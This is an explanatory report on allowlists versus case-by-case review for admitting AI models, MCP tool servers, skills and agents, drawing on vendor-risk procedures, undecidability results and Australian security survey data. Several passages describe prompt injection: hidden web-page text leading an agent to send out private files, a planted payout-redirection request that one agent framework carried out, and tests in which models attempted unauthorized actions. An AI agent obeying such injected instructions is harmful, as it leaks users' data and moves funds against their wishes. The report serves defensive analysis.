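# Allowlists and Case-by-Case Review for Deciding Which AI Models, Plugins and Agents May Act

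## The two methods and what each decides

Organizations that use AI have to decide which models, plugins and agents may run on their systems and access their data. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can take actions, such as editing files or sending messages, as well as produce text. The two basic methods of control are allowlists and case-by-case review. With an allowlist, the organization lists the items that may run and blocks everything else. With case-by-case review, a person or software judges each model, plugin, agent or action as it comes up. Both methods are older than AI agents. Security staff used allowlists to control the programs on office computers, and purchasing departments reviewed outside suppliers before handing them data.

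### Lists and defaults

A blocklist, the reverse of an allowlist, names the forbidden items and permits everything else, as conventional antivirus software does. The two differ most in how they treat a new program, which a blocklist lets run until somebody finds out that it is harmful and an allowlist blocks until somebody approves it. Refusing anything that nobody has expressly permitted is called default deny. *Application control*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC, treats this rule as central to allowlisting.

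*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the older words "whitelist" and "blacklist" and adds a "graylist" for items not yet established as benign or malicious. Application control, the software that enforces an allowlist on a computer, can block a graylisted program, ask the user or an administrator about it, or let it run. It can also work in audit mode, logging what runs without stopping anything, which is how most organizations are advised to begin. Only blocking amounts to default deny. A product that asks the user has switched to case-by-case review, even if its maker sells it as allowlisting.

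Sedgewick and colleagues also describe two main ways to fill the list. An organization can take a vendor's catalogue of known good programs and add its own, or it can scan a clean computer that no user has touched and treat whatever is on it as the baseline. With either method, a newly patched program can look like an unknown one and stop working. Administrators therefore often name "trusted updaters", such as the patching service, whose files join the list automatically. Many products can also trust everything from a given publisher. These shortcuts save a lot of work, but they can also approve programs that nobody in the organization has ever looked at.

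### Vendor risk assessment

In a vendor risk assessment, an organization judges an outside supplier, mostly from documents, before relying on it. Several American universities and hospitals publish their procedures, and the steps are largely similar.

The process begins with an intake form. Under Drexel University's *Third Party Risk Management*, the department that wants a service fills in a short form, and the security office uses it to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. The form in the Wharton School's *Risk Review Standard* covers the problem to solve, the intended use, the audience and the data involved. The next step is to rank vendors by risk, so that a catering firm gets less scrutiny than a payroll provider. ServiceNow's *VRM third-party risk tiering assessments*, documentation for a commercial risk-management product, lists six tiers from "None" to "Critical", each with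 its own questions and document requests.

The supplier then answers a questionnaire and sends supporting documents. Universities often use the HECVAT, a standard security questionnaire for higher education. The documents commonly include a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a service company's controls, and proof of certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Most of this evidence concerns the company and its procedures. It may reveal little about how a particular product behaves, which is often what is uncertain with AI.

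Reviewers turn the material into findings and a rating. Wharton multiplies threat, vulnerability, probability and impact, divides by the controls in place, and then assigns a rating of low, medium, high or critical. The inputs are judgments on scales from "very low" to "very high", so the formula is less exact than it looks. The security office can recommend against going ahead, or tell the department to proceed if it is willing to accept the risk. The department and the purchasing office make the final decision.

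When a review finds problems, the supplier has to fix them or somebody has to accept the risk. At Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, a cloud supplier that handles non-public data without an independent audit is ordinarily rated "Unsatisfactory". A business unit that still wants the supplier needs a senior leader to approve an exception, which can last no more than a year, while a member of the risk team presses the supplier for the missing evidence. An existing supplier might not need an exception if it shows that its audit report will arrive within 60 days, and neither might a supplier that a government has mandated.

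Approval is also supposed to expire. Wharton repeats the review at contract renewal and whenever the scope of a service changes. Penn Medicine requires a new review after a "significant change", meaning a major modification that affects data sharing, integration or access.

Banks follow a longer version of the same sequence. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which three US regulators issued in June 2023, covers planning, due diligence, the contract, monitoring and termination, with more effort for riskier relationships. If a supplier cannot or will not provide information, the bank should record the gap and consider other evidence, extra controls or a different supplier. In September 2026 the regulators proposed a replacement that drops many of the detailed lists of factors and no longer expects banks to keep extensive inventories of low-risk suppliers,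 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The change to inventories matters here because an inventory is the closest thing vendor review has to an allowlist. Comments close on December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the 2023 guidance remains in effect until the new version is final.

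### What an organization admits

Application control deals in programs and vendor assessment deals in companies. AI arrives in forms that fit neither category well.

A model may be downloaded as weights, the file of learned numbers that determines its behaviour, or used over the internet as a hosted service. The downloaded file stays the same until someone replaces it, and anyone can check that it hasn't changed by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. The provider of a hosted model can change it without changing its name or address.

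A tool server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* describes as an open standard for how applications share context with language models. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs, and the model can decide when to call it. The protocol's July 2026 rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allow a server's tools to change over time, so approving a server may also mean approving tools added later.

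A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Controls built to stop unapproved programs will generally let a text-only skill through. An optional extension to the Model Context Protocol now lets agents find skills through tool servers, so an approved server can bring in skills as well.

An agent combines all of these, and the combination can be dangerous even when each part is safe on its own. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on tool annotations treats risk as a property of the session rather than of any single server, because users routinely mix tools from several servers. One tool may read private files, another may fetch web pages and a third may run commands. A web page can carry a prompt injection, which is hidden text meant to make the agent reading it follow someone else's instructions. If the agent has unrestricted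 command access, obeying one such instruction is enough for it to send the private files out. A reviewer who checked each server separately could have approved all of them.

### Admission, reach and action

Calling an AI tool "approved" can refer to any of three decisions. Admission is whether people may use the tool at all, and for what purpose. Reach is which data and other tools it may access once admitted. Action is whether an agent may do one particular thing, such as delete a folder, when it proposes to. An organization can make each decision with an allowlist or by case-by-case review.

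| Decision | By list | By review |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The tool server's address is on the allowlist | A security team studies the supplier and rates the risk |
| Reach | Rules name the tools on that server that the agent may call | Reviewers accept the server for public data only |
| Action | A rule lets the agent run a certain command without asking | A person reads the proposed command and answers yes or no |

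Vendor assessments concentrate on admission, though good ones also limit reach. Penn Medicine, for example, tells staff to send a supplier only the data that the specific service needs. Decisions about actions come later and far more often. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the application that runs the model to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. Review therefore happens twice, as admission review before use and action approval during use, usually by different people. The admission reviewer may be a security specialist who has a week for the task, while the person approving an action is typically the user, in the middle of other work.

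### One request, handled both ways

Suppose a software engineer wants to connect Claude Code, a coding agent, to a new MCP server that would let it read and update tickets in her company's bug tracker. By default, she can connect any server. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reviews connectors before adding them to its directory but does not security-audit any MCP server, so her employer has to judge whether the server is safe.

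If the employer uses lists, an administrator can set up what Anthropic calls an approved catalog, in which users add the servers they want from a published list and Claude Code blocks the rest. When the engineer adds her server, the software checks the blocklist and then the allowlist. The server is on neither, so it does not load. The refusal is instant and takes no staff time, but nobody has assessed whether the server is dangerous. If the administrator had never set an allowlist, the server would have loaded, also without an assessment.

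If her employer uses case-by-case review, she opens a ticket. Under the procedure in Trinity College's *Third Party Vendor Risk Assessments*, staff would first check the catalogue for something suitable, and only then ask for forms and the vendor's documents. The college says this typically takes 7 to 10 days. The process may not suit a tool server. If a volunteer wrote the server and posted it online, no company can complete a questionnaire or pay for an audit, so the reviewers must read the code themselves or decide with little evidence.

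Suppose the reviewers accept the server on condition that the agent may read tickets but not change them. The administrator turns that decision into list entries by adding the server's address to the allowlist, blocking its write tools, and adding a rule that lets the agent use, without asking, any tool on the server whose name begins with "get".

According to Anthropic's documentation, when the agent proposes to run the project's tests, the engineer can approve the command once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The second option adds a rule to her own allowlist that applies to every future session in that code repository. Her approval of a file edit lasts only until the session ends.

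A month later the server's author adds a tool that fetches customers' attachments and gives it a name beginning with "get". The server's address still matches the allowlist and the tool's name matches the rule, so the agent can use the tool without a prompt. A policy like Penn Medicine's would call for a new review after a significant change, but somebody would have to notice the change first.

### The choice that remains

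Lists and reviews complement each other. Every entry on a list rests on some judgment, however thin, and an organization that never stored the results of its reviews would have to keep repeating them. Penn Medicine, for example, has staff search for an existing supplier profile before they file a new request. An organization still has to choose what happens to an item that nobody has judged yet, and how long a judgment lasts.

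Products let administrators choose how to handle items that nobody has judged. An administrator of GitHub's Copilot coding assistant who maintains a private registry, or catalogue, of tool servers can pick "Allow all" or "Registry only". *Permissions*, documentation from the software company Docker, describes a "safety mode" that governs any tool call no rule covers. How long a judgment lasts gets less attention and varies more. An approval may last for one command, one session, a year, the term of a contract, or until someone deletes it. NCSC New Zealand advises reviewing allowlist policies at least once a year. An organization that strictly denies unjudged items by default but grants permanent approvals to anyone who asks could easily be less protected than one with a looser default and approvals that expire.

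Deciding which arrangement works better requires evidence on both kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that a check flags. Specificity is the share of good items that it lets through, which matters because a control that blocks the engineer's harmless server does harm even when there is no attacker. The evidence also has to cover the staff needed to maintain lists and conduct reviews, the days people spend waiting for an answer, and whether either method can keep up when the items number in the thousands, change after approval, and act on instructions that no reviewer has read.

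## Arguments from principle: default denial, identity and behaviour

The best-known argument for allowlists is that anyone who writes rules for a large system will get some of them wrong, so it makes sense to prefer rules that do little harm when they are wrong. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. They called this principle "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. More than forty years later, *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of slides for a university security course, still used the page that sets out the principle.

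### Which mistakes people notice

If an administrator mistypes a tool server's address on an allowlist, the error blocks a server that staff want to use, and somebody will probably complain the same day. The same error on a blocklist leaves a dangerous server within reach. As Saltzer and Schroeder point out, ordinary use is unlikely to reveal such a gap, because people going about their work don't usually attempt improper access.

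The same thing can happen in one line of code. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a program that checks the payments an AI agent proposes. An early version rejected any amount that exceeded a limit. This let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because a test for whether NaN exceeds a limit is always false. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the limit, so it refuses NaN and other odd values the programmer never thought of.

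The argument for default denial applies only to mistakes that leave something out. An overly broad allowlist entry, such as a sweeping command rule, fails with as little warning as a gap in a blocklist. The argument also assumes that a wrongful refusal is the less harmful error, which isn't always true. Sedgewick and colleagues single out industrial control systems, which must keep working even during an attack. Blocking a harmless program there could be worse than admitting a doubtful one, although these systems run so few programs that an allowlist can be easier to maintain.

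Another reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave for refusing by default is that some items in any large system will get too little thought. The same reason supports case-by-case review, provided each item stays blocked until its review is finished. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, so that someone has a chance to judge whether they need it.

Another of their principles, "complete mediation", is less favourable to allowlists. It requires the system to check every access for authority. Designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone has to update that result if the authority changes. Every allowlist entry is a remembered result of this kind and needs the same updating.

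### What no reviewer can decide

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus, meaning one that infects other programs. This rules out a perfect reviewer, who could tell whether any program was harmful and would make lists unnecessary. Suppose a procedure D always answers correctly. A programmer can write a program that runs D on its own code and infects other programs only if D answers "not a virus". If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", the program spreads. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

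*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) also shows that perfect virus detection is impossible, using the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans takes any program P and attaches a virus that runs when P finishes. The combination infects something only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem. (P might itself be a virus, so Evans first redirects its file changes to a temporary copy.) Similar arguments work for almost any other behaviour, harmful or not.

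The proof shows only that any detector which always gives an answer is wrong about some program. It could still be right about nearly all the programs that people actually meet. Cohen noted that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus, though each detector can be evaded by some virus. Designers can also choose which errors to accept. As Evans observes, a detector that calls everything a virus never misses one, and an allowlist treats unlisted programs in much the same way.

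*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this reasoning to a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and must make sure they never perform a forbidden operation. The gatekeeper can prove a violation by running the program until it performs the operation. No system of checkable evidence can prove every safe program safe, because a program that has run without a violation might still commit one at the next step. One example in the paper is a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper came out. With a time limit, the question can always be answered, but for some programs a checker that is always right needs nearly the whole limit, so it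 saves little time compared with running the program.

Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the hard cases come from adversaries and are not typical. Random programs are not much like the ones an AI assistant writes, so this is only weak evidence about ordinary work. In any case, the finding offers little reassurance to an organization worried about attackers.

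The same paper contains what amounts to a mathematical case for allowlists. A gatekeeper can use a checkable list instead of judging every program, provided the list contains everything the organization must allow and nothing it must refuse. The gatekeeper can treat the remaining programs either way. Such a list will always omit some safe programs, however long it grows. The limit therefore affects both methods, but a reviewer who has to answer yes or no will sometimes admit something harmful, while a list keeper can stay safe by refusing more than necessary, as long as the entries are right.

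Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the argument to agents instead of the programs they write. They imagine a "relay" agent that runs a harmless program and, if it finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm means predicting whether the harmless program stops, which is impossible in general. Limits on memory and running time make the prediction possible, but it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method. They conclude that blocklists, allowlists and certificates can only be imperfect. They also show that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe together, much like the mix of tool servers described earlier.

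The relay needs a tool that will run any program it is given, so the proof as it stands does not cover an agent whose tools do only fixed things, such as looking up a calendar entry. An organization can choose which tools an agent has even if it cannot predict what the agent will do.

### How a list recognizes a program

Allowlists mostly avoid predicting behaviour. The software that enforces one checks whether a program is one that somebody approved, which is easier than predicting what the program will do. Sedgewick and colleagues describe five attributes that can be used for this check.

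| Attribute | What it catches | What it misses | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path (the folder that holds the program) | Programs in any other folder | A malicious file that someone puts in the approved folder | Few new entries, but strict control over who can change the folder |
| Filename | Programs with unlisted names | An infected or replaced file, or a malicious one that borrows a common name | Little, since names seldom change |
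| File size | Replacements of a different length | A malicious file made to the same length | A new entry whenever an update changes the size |
| Publisher's signature | Altered files and files from unlisted publishers | Unwanted or outdated programs from a listed publisher | A new entry for each new publisher or signing key |
| Hash | Any change to the file | Old, vulnerable versions whose hashes are still listed | A new entry for every update, and removal of old ones |

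An attacker can easily imitate a file's name or size, and a path is only as trustworthy as the controls on its folder. Sedgewick and colleagues advise against relying on any of these alone unless access to the files is tightly restricted. An allowlist entry that admits a hosted AI tool by its web address has a similar weakness, because the operator can change what runs there.

The difficult choice is between identifying files by signature and identifying them by hash. A digital signature lets anyone check that a file came from the holder of a particular signing key and has not changed since. An allowlist can be set to check the signature on each file or to accept everything a publisher signs. A publisher rule still applies after updates, so it needs little maintenance. But it assumes that all of the publisher's products deserve the same trust. A company that wants a vendor's text editor but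 not its remote-access tool cannot separate the two with a publisher rule alone. Old versions with known security holes usually have valid signatures too, so the rule would accept them.

A hash identifies one exact file, whatever its name or location, as long as the underlying cryptography is sound. But a security patch changes the hash just as tampering would. The patched software won't run until an administrator adds the new hash, and the vulnerable version can still run until someone removes the old one. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend checking the signature on a patch and then adding the hash of the patched file. They consider combining signatures and hashes the most accurate method in general, but warn that the upkeep can be a serious burden.

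Most ways to reduce that burden involve trusting somebody else's future decisions. The clearest example is a trusted updater, whose files are added to the list automatically. Many products let administrators trust particular users or network locations in the same way. Some also use reputation services, which rate publishers and other sources, to decide about new files that a person would otherwise have to review.

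An attacker who takes over a trusted updater can get files approved without anyone at the organization seeing them. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that this could compromise the allowlisting system and the computers it protects. An organization with many trusted updaters is really keeping a list of parties it trusts, and deciding which parties belong on it is much like vendor risk assessment.

### Programs that run what they are given

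Even a perfect match only establishes which program is running. That may be enough for a calculator, since the same file will keep doing roughly what it did before. It is not enough for an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever instructions someone gives it, such as the software that runs Python scripts or the part of an office program that runs macros.

Evans explains this with the theory of universal machines, which can simulate any other machine and treat a program as just more input. Approving an interpreter is therefore close to approving every program that anyone could write in its language. The interpreter's hash will match the approved one whether the script it runs sorts a spreadsheet or deletes it.

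Watching the interpreter's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. Cohen discusses compilers, which translate a programmer's text into a runnable program. Given particular inputs, and only then, a compiler may legitimately produce a new version of itself, which counts as viral behaviour under his definition. To know whether a given run is an attack, the observer has to judge the input, which raises again the question Cohen had proved undecidable.

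Some application control products can permit or block individual scripts, which works reasonably well when the scripts are files that rarely change. Others can only permit or block a whole class of scripts, generally by blocking the interpreter. With these products, an organization whose staff need Python has to allow every Python script or find another control.

### The confused deputy

A trusted program can also do harm when nobody has given it any code to run. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler stored in a folder called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in SYSX, so staff had given it permission to write to that folder, which also held the company's billing records. One customer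 named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

An allowlist would not have helped, since the compiler was an approved program and nobody had tampered with it. A review might not have helped either. Hardy says the code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler permission to write to SYSX. To foresee the problem, a reviewer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

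Hardy considers having the compiler check filenames and finds no rule that works. Blocking the name of the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and blocking all of SYSX would stop people with a legitimate reason to write there. He traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler could not indicate which one it was using for a given request. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources.

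His preferred solution is a "capability", which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The customer would hand the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no ticket for that file. The authority for each write comes with the request, so nobody has to predict the compiler's behaviour.

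### How far an agent is the same case

An agent resembles a software interpreter that takes instructions in ordinary language. Even if the model and the software around it stay exactly as approved, their behaviour depends on the text they receive, some of it from strangers. Unlike an interpreter, though, an agent may refuse a valid instruction. Mellafe Zuvic summarizes tests on 27 models in which planted text asked for an unauthorized action and presented it as part of the user's task. Fifteen flagship models attempted the action in 19% of trials on average, and twelve cheaper models in 60%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for one model to 100% for others. The choice of model therefore matters a good deal, and admission review can usefully examine it, although a low average in a test does not guarantee that a model will resist an attacker who keeps trying.

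Screening text before it reaches the model has limits too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for any model there is a very similar one with harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can reliably detect. The proof relies on specially constructed models and prompts. It also does not rule out a filter that does about as much computing as the model, though running one on everything an agent reads would be expensive.

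The comparison with Hardy's compiler depends on who gives the orders. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) reserve "confused deputy" for cases where a legitimate user gets an agent to use permissions that the user lacks. In their example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, which the agent can look up but the employee cannot. This is almost exactly Hardy's case, and the remedy is for the agent to act with the employee's permissions instead of its own. The paper treats injected instructions separately. These come from an outsider, and the user, who may be entitled to the data, never asked for the action.

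David C uses the term more broadly and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a language model, because the model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. This seems to be the important difference. Hardy's compiler treated a filename as a filename, so its designers could attach the right authority to it, but an agent might treat any sentence in an email as an instruction.

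Telling agents to ignore outsiders would not work either, since people often want them to follow outside instructions. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from the web. The agent should obey "Bake at 350°F" even though a stranger wrote it, but "Email all customer data" in a message the agent is summarizing is an attack. The same command to delete a file may be routine or a breach, depending on who asked and why. An allowlist that checks only the command cannot distinguish the two. A reviewer could, but she would have to know which text led the agent to propose the action, which Siu and colleagues say has to be inferred from the workings of the neural network.

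Hardy's approach of limiting authority does carry over in part. David C recommends giving a model only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to private files, so an instruction to send them out would fail however the model interpreted it. The drawback is that the user may have wanted the agent to check the email against those files.

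Another approach is to authorize each call by its contents. Mellafe Zuvic examined three kits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three let developers limit which tools an agent has, but none checks whether the values in a call are authorized. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant account, LangChain carried out a planted request to redirect payouts to an attacker. The payment checker with the NaN bug, now corrected, refused the same request because the attacker's account was not on the operator's list. It also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized attempts by an AI attacker that adapted to each refusal, and it let through all 10 harmless calls. Mellafe Zuvic built both the checker and the tests, so the results are encouraging but only modest evidence.

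The checker works only if the model's output cannot alter the list of accounts. Otherwise, an injected instruction could change both the list and the request. Somebody must also be able to list the permitted values in advance. This is feasible for a merchant's payout accounts, which are few and known, but would be much harder for the contents of an email to a customer, even when the customer's address is on an allowlist.

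## Field evidence on application allowlisting

Security guidance often presents application allowlisting as one of the most effective defences. An influential early source for this claim is the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), then called the Defence Signals Directorate (DSD). It is Australia's signals intelligence agency and also advises the government on cyber security.

### The Australian ranking

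In February 2010 DSD published *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions*, a ranked list of 35 measures against targeted attacks. These attacks often begin with a malicious email written for one particular employee. DSD drew the ranking from reported incidents and from weaknesses it found when testing government networks. DSD estimated that organizations could have prevented at least 70% of the targeted intrusions it dealt with in 2009 by adopting the first four measures.

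DSD's 2011 edition ranked application allowlisting fourth, after patching applications, patching operating systems and limiting who has administrator rights. DSD estimated that the four together would have prevented at least 85% of the intrusions it handled in 2010. Allowlisting moved to first in the 2012 edition and was still first in ASD's 2014 edition.

This evidence comes from people who investigated real attacks, but we can learn little from it about allowlisting alone. The 85% figure covers four measures combined, and DSD gave no separate figure for any of them. It is also an estimate of what would have happened, since nobody observed the same attacks on the same networks with and without the measures. DSD could count only the intrusions it responded to, so any that went unnoticed are missing.

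The meaning of the 85% also changed. In 2012 DSD wrote that at least 85% of the previous year's intrusions involved unsophisticated techniques that the four measures would have "mitigated", a weaker word than "prevented". ASD's later *'Top 4' strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions* explains why the government made the measures compulsory for its agencies, and it applies the figure to intrusion techniques instead of intrusions. The two percentages could differ a lot, because attackers may use one common technique many times.

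In its tables, DSD rates each measure against three stages of an attack: running malicious code, spreading through the network and taking data out. Allowlisting is the only one of the 35 measures with a plain "yes" for all three, which may help explain its high ranking. But it had the same ratings in 2011, when it ranked fourth, so the ratings can't fully explain the ranking.

DSD was more modest in the detailed advice behind the ranking, writing that whether allowlisting provides a "reasonable barrier" to intrusions of low to moderate sophistication depends on the product, its settings and which folders users can save files in and run programs from.

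### Studies of real organizations

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, tried to rank security controls using only studies of real organizations facing real attackers. Three years earlier, a review of academic studies had concluded that the evidence could not show which measures reduce harm. Woods and Seymour added industry reports, partly because insurers know which of their customers suffered losses.

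Woods and Seymour found 18 suitable studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, and extracted 128 variables from them. Each variable has a number that describes how a control or practice relates to an outcome, such as an insurance claim or an infected computer. They did not pool the numbers because the studies used different measurements and statistical methods. Instead, they grouped similar variables and looked for controls that ranked near the top in study after study.

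Reducing the "attack surface", the parts of a network that give attackers an opening, came first. Organizations do this by closing unused network ports, for example, or by simplifying their systems. Patching quickly came second. Woods and Seymour report no results for application control.

That absence is weak evidence against allowlisting, because most of the studies relied on network measurements, typically outside scans, which can examine an organization's web and mail servers but can't show which programs a laptop will run. Woods and Seymour call this the "searchlight effect" and advise against reading much into a lack of findings about a particular control. Some of the results on attack surface may support allowlisting indirectly. One study linked peer-to-peer file sharing to infection by botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and an allowlist is one way to keep file-sharing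 programs off office machines.

Woods and Seymour also explain why they excluded hypothetical estimates. In one study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic security measures, researchers invented four companies and drew 200 known software vulnerabilities at random. Of these, 137 could have affected the companies, and the scheme's measures fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. But the researchers assumed that companies install patches on time, which many don't, and real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random. DSD based its 85% on actual intrusions, so the figure reflects what real attackers did. The defences were still hypothetical, though, and agencies might not have run them as well as DSD supposed.

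### What the hardening result measured

Among the review's findings on attack surface, the largest effect comes from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. In that analysis, organizations that used "hardening techniques" were 5.58 times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that didn't. The next strongest control had a ratio of 2.92. Marsh McLennan brokers cyber insurance and sells cyber advice, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its questionnaire predicts claims.

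Marsh McLennan matched organizations' answers to its security questionnaire with a year of claims data, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the incident rate among organizations that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes". A ratio above one means that organizations without the control had a higher incident rate. The data include events that customers reported to their insurer but that caused no insured loss.

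The 5.58 for "hardening" comes from a single question about whether the organization's configuration tools "enforce and redeploy configuration settings to systems". Administrators can use such tools to distribute an allowlist, so some organizations that answered "yes" may have had one. Others may have used the tools only for password rules and network settings, without application control, and the answers don't separate the two groups.

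The 2.92 comes from a question about managing administrator rights on individual computers, so it doesn't measure allowlisting either. Removing those rights can stop people installing software, but DSD warned that preventing installation is not the same as allowlisting, because a program can run without being installed. Marsh McLennan published ratios for 13 questions, and none is about application control.

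The 5.58 ratio is also less reliable than it looks, because 96% of organizations answered "yes" to the hardening question. If 1,000 organizations answered and the overall incident rate was 9.6%, the figure Marsh McLennan gives for all industries, a ratio of 5.58 would mean that about 18 of the 40 organizations without hardening had an incident, compared with about 78 of the other 960. If five of those 18 had avoided one, the ratio would have dropped to 4. An organization without such a common control probably lacks other protections too. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately and acknowledged that organizations tend to adopt them together.

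### Having a control and using it fully

Woods and Seymour concluded that how an organization implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Their clearest example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%, but in the Marsh McLennan data it had the weakest effect of the controls tested, with a ratio of 1.44. Woods and Seymour suggest that some of the benefit disappears when organizations apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh McLennan's clients may face more capable attackers.

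The individual questions partly fit the first explanation. Requiring multi-factor authentication had a ratio of 1.25 for remote logins, 0.85 for administrators and 0.84 for access to the most sensitive data. Only organizations that did all three reached 1.44. The ratios below one mean that organizations with the extra protection had more incidents, probably because organizations with valuable data attract more attacks and also require more proof at login.

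Marsh McLennan's later work is closer to the choices that allowlisting involves, though it concerns endpoint detection and response, software that watches computers for suspicious activity. In Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), each 25% increase in the share of computers with this software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Organizations that set the software to block activity, not just report it, did better still, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Allowlisting products offer a similar choice between audit mode and blocking. An organization that runs one in audit mode on half its laptops could honestly answer "yes" when a questionnaire asks whether it has application control, even though the product would not block any programs.

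For this reason Woods and Seymour doubt that governments can reduce risk by requiring specific controls. They would prefer governments to help administrators do the work well, for instance by funding public catalogues of the vulnerabilities that attackers are using.

### Application control in the Australian government

DSD's four measures are now part of the Essential Eight, which adds multi-factor authentication, limits on Microsoft Office macros, restrictions on risky application features and regular backups. ASD rates each measure for maturity from 0 to 3. Since July 2022, Australian government departments and other non-corporate bodies have had to reach Level 2 on all eight.

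ASD surveys government bodies every year on their progress. *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports that 180 organizations, or 94%, took part. Only 22% had reached Level 2 overall, up from 15% in 2024 but below the 25% of 2023. An organization's overall level is that of its weakest measure, so one that falls short of Level 2 on any of the eight measures does not reach it overall, even if it does well on the other seven.

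For application control alone, 48% reached Level 2 or higher. It ranked sixth of the eight measures, ahead of restricting administrator rights and multi-factor authentication.

| Survey year | Level 2 for application control | Level 2 on all eight measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 57% | 25% |
| 2024 | 36% | 15% |
| 2025 | 48% | 22% |

ASD attributes the fall after 2023 to new requirements for Level 2. In November 2023 it began to require a yearly review of the allowlist rules and the use of Microsoft's recommended block list, which had previously been necessary only for Level 3. Organizations that did neither lost their rating even if nothing on their computers had changed, so the fall does not mean that organizations switched their allowlists off. The set of respondents also changed, since only 87% of government bodies answered in 2023, according to ASD (2023).

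ASD made the change because attackers were increasingly "living off the land", or using legitimate software already on a computer instead of bringing their own. An allowlist does little against this when the software is on the list. Microsoft's block list names legitimate programs that attackers can use to get around application control, some of which run whatever code they are given, like the interpreters discussed earlier. The Australian government, which had told its agencies to deny everything by default, therefore began requiring a blocklist too. The size of the drop suggests that many allowlists that met the old standard had no blocklist, or had rules that nobody regularly reviewed.

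These figures are self-reported. They also count "compensating controls", substitutes that should protect equally well, as ASD's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience* notes for the 22%. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that the national audit office found the Department of Parliamentary Services relying on such substitutes for seven of the eight measures, and that they fell short in each case. That is only one department, but it is a reason to treat 48% as an upper estimate.

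The 48% also doesn't measure how many organizations obey the rule, because 79 of the 180 respondents were corporate bodies and government companies, which the policy encourages but does not require to take part in the survey. Old technology is another obstacle. In 2025, 59% of respondents said it had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, and they most often blamed a lack of money or of a workable replacement.

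Later surveys may be hard to compare with these. ASD has announced a successor to the Essential Eight called ASD Essentials. According to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, it moves away from maturity levels, and organizations will report on their security area by area.

### Where allowlisting suits and what it costs

The Australian figures show that allowlisting is difficult even for organizations with a legal or political reason to adopt it. The difficulty depends largely on the computers involved, and Sedgewick and colleagues distinguish three settings.

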